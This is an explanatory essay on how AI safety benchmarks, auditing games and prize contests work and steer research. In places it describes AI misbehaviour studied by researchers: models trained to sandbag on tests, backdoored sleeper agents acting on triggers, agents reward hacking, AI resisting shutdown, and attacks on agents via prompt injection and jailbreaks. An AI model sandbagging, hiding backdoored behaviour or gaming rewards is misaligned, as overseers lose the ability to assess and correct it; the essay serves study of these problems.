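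*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a tougher game that AISI ran. One team trained five models, some of which deliberately underperformed on tests, and a second team could not reliably identify which ones. Extra training on a single correct demonstration restored the underperforming models' full ability, but it sometimes improved the honest models too, which led to false alarms. Including honest models made this a better test than the Anthropic game, in which there was always something to find. Real auditors don't know in advance whether there is anything to find, and an auditor who always reports a hidden objective will never miss one.

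### Do planted faults resemble natural ones?

Software engineers have tested whether planted faults are a good substitute for real ones. In 2005 James Andrews, Lionel Briand and Yvan Labiche compared real faults with faults that people had planted by hand and faults that a program had generated by making small changes to the code. The generated faults were about as easy to detect as the real ones, but the hand-planted faults were harder to detect. In 2014 René Just and colleagues studied 357 real faults in five programs. For 73% of them, a test that caught the real fault also caught some generated fault that ordinary tests had missed. A seeding estimate would be least reliable for the other 27%, which had no such counterpart.

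The evidence for AI is thinner, and it suggests that auditors' success depends heavily on how a fault was planted. *AuditBench* (2026) provides 56 language models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, planted by different training methods. Auditors succeeded much more often with models that had learned the behaviour from written descriptions than with models that had learned it from examples. If two ways of planting the same behaviour give such different results, there is little reason to expect auditors to find a behaviour that nobody planted at either rate.

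Planted behaviour may also leave unusually clear traces. In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), Anthropic researchers tested models they had trained to misbehave on a trigger. A very simple detector that read the models' internal activity distinguished almost perfectly between cases where a model was about to misbehave and cases where it wasn't. The researchers warned that the training might have made the planted behaviour stand out, and that naturally arising deception might be harder to detect this way. There is no large collection of naturally arising hidden objectives on which to test this.

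Organisers can reduce the problem by planting faults with several methods, keeping the methods secret and having a separate team try to make the faults hard to find, as the 2022 trojan contest and AISI did. They can also add faults found in earlier systems. Separate detection rates for easy and subtle faults show how quickly a search's success falls as faults get harder to find, which a single overall percentage would hide.

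Poor results are easier to interpret than good ones. A method that recovers 16% of planted triggers can't support a claim that a model has no backdoor unless backdoors outside the contest are much easier to find. An attacker will try to make them harder to find. A method that finds every planted fault has passed a useful test, but developers still need a reason to think it would find a fault nobody designed.

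## How contests steer what safety researchers work on

A contest also affects which problems people work on, including people who never enter it. The last of the five conditions for a useful leaderboard was that the score rewards the same work the goal requires, as it mostly does for dictation software. When the goal is a system that never fails, researchers can spend years raising a score by fixing failures that no real attacker would have used.

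### Fewer data sets, fewer methods

Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, measured how narrowly machine learning researchers choose their benchmarks. They took 26,691 papers on 133 tasks from Papers With Code, a community-run catalogue, and counted how often the papers on each task used each data set. From the counts they calculated a Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality of income. For a task with n data sets, where data set i has x<sub>i</sub> uses and the average is x̄, the version corrected for small samples is

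$$G = \frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j}|x_i-x_j|}{2n(n-1)\,\bar{x}}$$

The Gini coefficient is 0 if papers use all the data sets equally and 1 if they all use the same one. The median across tasks was 0.60 in 2020, which is the value for a task with four data sets if one has 70% of the uses and the others have 10% each. After adjusting for the size and age of each task, Koch and colleagues found that the coefficient had risen by 0.113 since 2015.

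For most tasks, researchers had created more new data sets than they had borrowed from other tasks, but they used the new ones less. In more than half of the computer vision tasks, borrowed data sets made up at least 71.9% of use. Twelve institutions had introduced the data sets that accounted for more than half of all uses. Natural language processing was a partial exception, with less borrowing and a slower rise in concentration, if any.

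Koch and colleagues acknowledge that some concentration is healthy, because researchers can compare results only if they use the same test. The catalogue also covers few papers from before 2015.

*From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) argues that benchmarking helped to turn AI research into an "epistemic monoculture", a field that pursues one approach, ever-larger neural networks, and judges it by one value, predictive accuracy. Koch and Peterson interviewed 45 researchers, officials and executives, and searched 90,000 papers published in 14 leading venues between 1993 and 2018 for keywords of five approaches. Papers on deep learning multiplied from 2013. Papers on the other approaches continued at about the same rate, so their share of a fast-growing field shrank. Koch and Peterson explain this shift by arguing that if a paper needs a record score, the safest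 career choice is to make a slight improvement to the current record holder.

Koch and Peterson's own history suggests that benchmarks can't be the only reason AI research narrowed to neural networks. Benchmarking began in the late 1980s, and for about 25 years several families of methods flourished under it. The field narrowed only after graphics processors and very large data sets had given neural networks an advantage that other methods couldn't match. At the same time, the companies with the most data were overtaking the government as funders. A field without leaderboards might have converged on neural networks too, because they worked better. Koch and Peterson call it "unanswerable" whether a monoculture is better or worse than basic science at producing knowledge.

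Benchmarks have also helped unpopular methods gain acceptance. In DARPA's first speech recognition contest, in 1987, a type of statistical model that linguists had dismissed as "dumb engineering" narrowly beat a rule-based system, and the next year it won decisively. Neural networks were later stigmatized too. Andrew Gordon Wilson, one of the researchers interviewed in *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), thinks the field might have taken many more years to accept them without ImageNet, though that is also a guess.

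The pressure to compete on leaderboards varies between fields. For *The Trust Paradox*, Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) interviewed eight computer scientists about leaderboards for language models. All three who worked on natural language processing said that reviewers expected comparisons with the top-ranked models. Those in systems and privacy felt no such pressure, because their fields judge work by theoretical guarantees such as formal proofs. Five of the eight knew little or nothing about these leaderboards. One language researcher looked for topics that leaderboards covered badly, so rankings can also steer people away from crowded problems. The study is too small to show how common any of this is.

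### Attacks that nobody needed

Research on adversarial examples had its own narrow standard, which limited how much an attacker could change each colour value in an image. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Justin Gilmer and colleagues asked who would attack a system within that limit. They examined the scenarios that papers on defences used as motivation, a common one being an attacker who subtly alters a stop sign so that a self-driving car misreads it. That attacker could instead cover the sign or knock it down. Similarly, a spammer needs a message that gets through and sells something, but it doesn't have to look almost identical to an earlier message.

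Gilmer and colleagues knew of no convincing case in which an attacker had to keep the change imperceptible. They concluded that papers on defences had mostly studied "abstract, toy games" unrelated to any specific security concern. They also pointed out that an attacker can look for a system's ordinary mistakes, which some defences make more common. The adversarially trained network of 2017 misclassifies 12.9% of unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs, compared with 5.2% for the undefended network on the same ranking. An attacker who tries unaltered photographs until one is misclassified would therefore need fewer attempts, on average, against the defended network.

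The rule was reasonable even without a realistic attacker, because it is precise enough for anyone to check whether an attack is allowed, and because a program that fails on invisible changes is unlikely to cope with larger ones. Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues agree in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) that simplified problems help drive progress, but suggest that researchers avoid focusing too heavily on any one of them. They recommend studying attacks that designers don't know about in advance and attacks that people can see, such as rotating an image to get past a copyright filter.

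RobustBench opened two years after Gilmer's paper, and its best-known ranking still uses the limit of 8. Its scores are more trustworthy, but Gilmer's question about who the attacker is remains open.

### Paid for papers

Cryptographers need publications too, and Bernstein argues that this gives them a collective interest in designs that are close to failing. A broken cipher can lead to two papers, one on the attack and one on the replacement. Its designers suffer brief embarrassment at worst and gain a citation. "Boring" ciphers that never needed replacing would leave less to write about. Users bear the damage when a cipher breaks, while cryptographers customarily blame the design rather than its designers.

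In his view, the same incentive leads researchers to exaggerate the importance of speed, which already decides many contests between ciphers that look equally secure. If every cipher had to use twice as many rounds as seemed necessary, new attacks would be less alarming and papers would be harder to publish, so researchers have a reason to say the extra rounds would make ciphers too slow.

One of Bernstein's examples is a 2020 paper on digital signatures, which assumes that websites can't accept a few hundred milliseconds of extra delay. The paper cites a press release in which Akamai, a company that delivers web pages, warned that a 100-millisecond delay could affect online sales. Akamai's underlying report put the loss at up to 7%. In its data, about 12% of visits from desktop computers ended in a purchase when pages loaded in 1.8 seconds, and only about 6% when they took 4 seconds. But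 the figure was also about 6% at 1.1 seconds, so the same reasoning would imply that delay can increase sales. Akamai attributed the low figure at 1.1 seconds to the kinds of page involved, and Bernstein points out that differences between pages could also explain the low figure at 4 seconds. He admits to the same bias, since much of his own research is on making software faster.

Bernstein argues from incentives and examples, and does not measure whether cryptographers who have less need to publish choose larger security margins. The need to publish also motivates cryptographers to attack ciphers, which is a large part of why cipher contests expose weak designs so quickly. Cryptographers with these same incentives produced AES, which still has no practical break. The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that designers have little to gain from a margin as wide as Serpent's.

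### The case for measurable targets

People who want more safety benchmarks usually accept that scores steer researchers, and they want to use that influence. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues cite an estimate that developers make about 75% of the decisions most critical to a system's safety early in its development. They argue that a larger community of safety researchers could have solutions ready by then, and that regulators could set higher standards if those solutions existed. In *Pragmatic AI Safety*, a 2022 series of posts, Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside urged safety researchers to turn their concerns into problems with measurable results, so that the much larger field of machine learning could work on them.

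An open problem can quickly become a contest. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* listed hidden trojans as an open problem in 2021, and the Trojan Detection Challenge, which Hendrycks helped to organise, was taking entries the next year. Newcomers could enter without accepting any view about the long-term dangers of AI.

The Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks directs, then offered prizes for the benchmarks themselves. Its SafeBench competition opened in March 2024 with $250,000 in prize money and drew nearly 100 submissions. In 2025 the judges awarded three prizes of $50,000 and five of $20,000. The top three went to Cybench, which tests how well AI agents carry out hacking exercises; AgentDojo, which tests whether agents resist prompt injection; and BackdoorLLM, which collects backdoor attacks on language models.

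SafeBench paid people to choose the task, which is where safety leaderboards most often go wrong. But a good task can still give misleading scores. Two weak defences looked strong against AgentDojo's fixed attacks until Nasr and colleagues attacked them adaptively. The AgentDojo paper describes it as an environment for others to extend with new attacks, not as a fixed test, but people who want a score for a paper have a reason to run it unchanged.

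Recruiting scientists to a new topic may also be harder than the argument assumes. In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), the economist Kyle Myers studied how biomedical researchers responded when the US National Institutes of Health offered money for particular topics. Getting scientists to move even slightly from their usual work took substantial funding. A benchmark might do this for less money because it supplies the data and the problem, but Myers did not study benchmarks.

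### Safetywashing

Even if benchmarks do attract researchers, they may attract them to work that AI companies would have done anyway. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues, among them Hendrycks, tested how far safety benchmarks measure something other than general ability. They proceeded in three steps:

1. They collected the scores of dozens of language models on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming.
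2. They reduced these to one capability score for each model, using principal component analysis. This method finds the weighted combination of tests that accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible, in this case about three quarters of it.
3. They calculated the rank correlation between the capability score and the score on each safety benchmark. A value of 1 means that the safety benchmark puts the models in the same order as capability does, and 0 means that the two orders are unrelated.

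The correlation with capability was about 0.8 for ETHICS, a test of moral judgement, and about the same for TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. The scoring rule sometimes affected the correlation more than the subject did. For example, a model is well calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. One common measure of calibration, the Brier score, also rewards correct answers, and its correlation with capability was above 0.9. A measure of calibration error alone had a correlation of about 0.2.

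There were important exceptions. More capable models were not reliably better at resisting jailbreaks or less likely to flatter users. On WMDP, which tests for knowledge useful in making weapons, they were more dangerous. So the study gives no reason to expect that general progress will solve the problem of deliberate attacks. Ren and colleagues asked designers to report how every new safety benchmark correlates with capability, partly so that companies couldn't present an ordinary gain in capability as a gain in safety.

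A safety benchmark can still be useful when its scores correlate highly with capability. A model that doesn't know the answer can't give a true one, so some of what people want from a safe model may depend on capability. If so, that part still matters but needs no special research effort. The correlation also comes from comparing different models, whereas a safety researcher usually changes one model and looks at the effect. Such a change can improve a TruthfulQA score without making the model more capable.

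A low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good either. Scoring models at random would give a correlation near zero. If funders paid for low correlations, designers could get them by adding noise or picking obscure tasks. The correlation is useful for rejecting a bad claim of progress, but choosing a target still requires an argument about what causes harm.

Some of the same researchers put the finding to better use in MASK, a 2025 benchmark that measures honesty separately from accuracy. It uses a model's answer to a neutral question to establish what the model takes to be true, then compares that with the model's answer under pressure to respond differently. It counts a lie only if the two answers conflict. Larger models were more accurate but not more honest.

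Four of the eight SafeBench winners, including Cybench, measure abilities that could be dangerous, such as hacking or laboratory skill. Their scores are designed to rise with capability, so governments can use them as a warning. But a leaderboard that rewarded developers for high scores would encourage them to strengthen those abilities.

### Arguments against relying on scores

Some safety researchers object to using leaderboards at all, even with well-chosen benchmarks. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field, drew on computer security in a 2017 dialogue, *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*. A designer with ordinary paranoia imagines attacks and blocks each one, for example by guarding the file that holds users' passwords. A designer with a security mindset stores only scrambled versions of the passwords that are hard to reverse, so the system's safety doesn't depend on the file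 never being stolen. Yudkowsky argues that advanced AI needs this second way of thinking, because a powerful optimiser will find gaps that its designers never imagined. A leaderboard of known failures trains people in ordinary paranoia, since they can climb it by patching one failure after another.

Quintin Pope, a machine learning researcher, replied to Yudkowsky's broader case in a 2023 post. He argued that security is an unusual field because intelligent opponents are looking for flaws, and a model in training is not an opponent unless its developers make it one. Machine learning methods also often work even when nobody had an argument beforehand that they would. This is a serious objection to treating every model as an opponent, but it doesn't apply to jailbreaks and prompt injection, where the opponents are people. Even without an attacker, the reward hacking that Gray Swan's tracker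 counts shows that some agents exploit gaps in their instructions, though it doesn't show that they search for gaps in every safeguard.

John Wentworth makes a different argument in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022). If people can make advanced AI safe by trial and error, they will probably do so, because companies are good at fixing problems they can see. Most of the danger therefore lies in the cases where trial and error fails. The first serious failure might leave nobody able to try again, or developers might select for systems that hide their faults. Suppose trial and error has an 80% chance of working, and that the risk of catastrophe is 1% if it works and 50% if it doesn't. The total risk is

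$$0.8\times 0.01 + 0.2\times 0.5 = 10.8\%$$

and 93% of it comes from the cases where trial and error fails. A leaderboard is an organised form of trial and error, so it would help least where most of the danger is.

In the example, removing 4% of the risk in the hard cases would lower the total by 0.4 points, as much as removing half of the risk in the easy cases. Research on the hard cases could therefore be worthwhile even if research without feedback rarely achieves much, as one reply holds. A better reply is that researchers can change which cases are hard. Auditing games, for instance, are meant to make hidden faults visible so that developers can fix them by trial and error. Lowering the chance that trial and error fails from 20% to 18% would reduce the total risk by about 1 point. On these numbers, better measurement is among the most valuable things to work on, provided that it covers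 the faults developers would otherwise miss.

In *My Research Methodology* (2021), Paul Christiano, founder of the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC), explains how he uses the worst case. He proposes a way of training AI, then tries to tell a plausible story in which that training produces a system that works against its users. If he can, he changes the proposal or drops it. Thinking of a story takes far less time than running an experiment, so he can discard many ideas quickly. He can also consider failures that would appear only in models more capable than any that exist.

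The drawback is that a plausible story may still be unlikely, so a method that would work in practice may fail the test, and perhaps no method can pass it. If none can, the test doesn't help researchers choose between imperfect methods, just as the worst-case formula could not separate the two chatbot filters. Christiano had earlier helped develop training from human feedback, which has no worst-case guarantee but became a standard way to make chatbots follow instructions.

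### Prizes for ideas

In early 2022 ARC turned this method into a contest on how to get an AI to report what it knows, a problem ARC calls eliciting latent knowledge. In ARC's example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the cameras will show. A thief might tamper with a camera so that the diamond still seems to be there. The AI's internal state may contain the truth, so ARC wants to train a second program, a reporter, to answer questions by reading that state.

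People can check the reporter's answers only when they know the truth themselves. One possible reporter describes what is really in the vault, while another describes what a person would believe after watching the video. Both give the same answers in every case that people can check, so they would get the same score on any leaderboard based on those cases. Their answers differ only when the cameras mislead people, which is when people need the reporter.

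Entrants had to propose a training method that would produce the truthful reporter, and ARC looked for a counterexample. One method in ARC's original report was to prefer the simpler reporter, on the theory that reading out an answer takes less machinery than imitating a person. ARC's counterexample was an AI that understands the world in terms very different from human ones. Translating its knowledge could be more complicated than imitating a person, and then the preference for simplicity would select the wrong reporter.

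ARC received 197 proposals. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000. It had offered up to $50,000 for a single proposal, but nobody won that much. When it announced the results, ARC grouped the leading ideas by approach and published counterexamples to them. It mainly learned which approaches occur to capable people and why they fall short. The next person to try the problem could use those reasons, which a leaderboard's list of scores would not have provided.

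Two other prizes had looser criteria for judging ideas. The AI Alignment Prize, which Zvi Mowshowitz and Vladimir Slepnev ran with Christiano's support, began in late 2017. Its first round drew more than 40 entries and paid $15,000. The top award went to Scott Garrabrant for classifying the ways a measure fails once people use it as a target. Garrabrant already worked full time on AI safety at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, so the prize may have rewarded his work without redirecting it. The fourth and last round, which closed at the end of 2018, drew only ten entries.

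The AI Alignment Awards, launched in November 2022, offered prizes of up to $100,000 for work on two questions: how to keep an AI from pursuing the wrong goal in new situations, and how to design one that does not resist being switched off. Elliott Thornley, a philosopher, won a prize for a proposal on the second question. He and colleagues later tested the idea by training simple simulated agents. Organisers of such prizes hope for this sort of outcome, in which someone from another discipline brings a new idea that others can test.

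### Dependence on judges

A judged prize avoids some faults of a leaderboard because judges can reject an entry that follows the rules but defeats their purpose, and can reward an instructive failure. But entrants then have to please the judges, whose opinions may be no better than a score.

Expert judgement is noisy. In 2021 the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, sent nearly 900 papers to two separate committees. The committees disagreed about 23% of them, and one rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. Experts can also all miss the same error. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of Kempe's proof of the four colour theorem, which passed peer review and stood for years before anyone found the flaw.

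ARC's contest relied less on its judges' taste than the other two prizes did, because its judges had to give a counterexample that entrants and outsiders could examine. The other two had no comparable test. But ARC's contest still depended on judgment. A program can check each step of a SAT proof, whereas ARC's staff had to decide whether a counterexample was plausible enough to count. An entrant who thought it absurd could argue but had no way to prove it.

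Jairo Diaz-Rodriguez suggests a firmer standard for ideas in general in *Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research* (2026). An idea should predict a visible pattern in real models, and its author should run an experiment designed to look for that pattern, whether or not the result beats any record. Small groups could run many of these experiments, and judges would have evidence to assess. But Diaz-Rodriguez accepts coarse patterns with some exceptions, and a single exception matters when success means the absence of failure. The standard would therefore be better suited to claims about why a defence works than to claims that it never fails.

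### What they would have done otherwise

Showing that a contest steered research requires knowing what the researchers would have done without it. That evidence is missing for almost every claim in this debate. Koch and colleagues had no comparison group of fields without benchmarks. Gilmer and colleagues could show that the attacks were unrealistic, but not that the researchers who studied them would otherwise have studied realistic ones. Many might have worked on ordinary image classification. The totals for SafeBench and ARC's contest show how many people entered, but some of the entries may have been work that was already under way.

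Researchers can collect such evidence. Liam Brunt, Josh Lerner and Tom Nicholas studied the prizes that the Royal Agricultural Society of England gave for farm machinery between 1839 and 1939. For part of that time, the society rotated the prize categories on a fixed schedule, so a category did not get a prize merely because inventors were already excited about it. This let the researchers compare the same categories in years with and without a prize. They found that prizes attracted many more competitors and improved patent quality, and that medals mattered more than money.

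A funder of AI safety prizes could copy this by listing ten suitable problems and offering prizes for them in random order. It could also ask entrants at registration what they would work on if the contest did not exist. Comparing the problems over several years would show whether a prize brings in new researchers or takes them from other safety work, which can't be determined from the number of entries.
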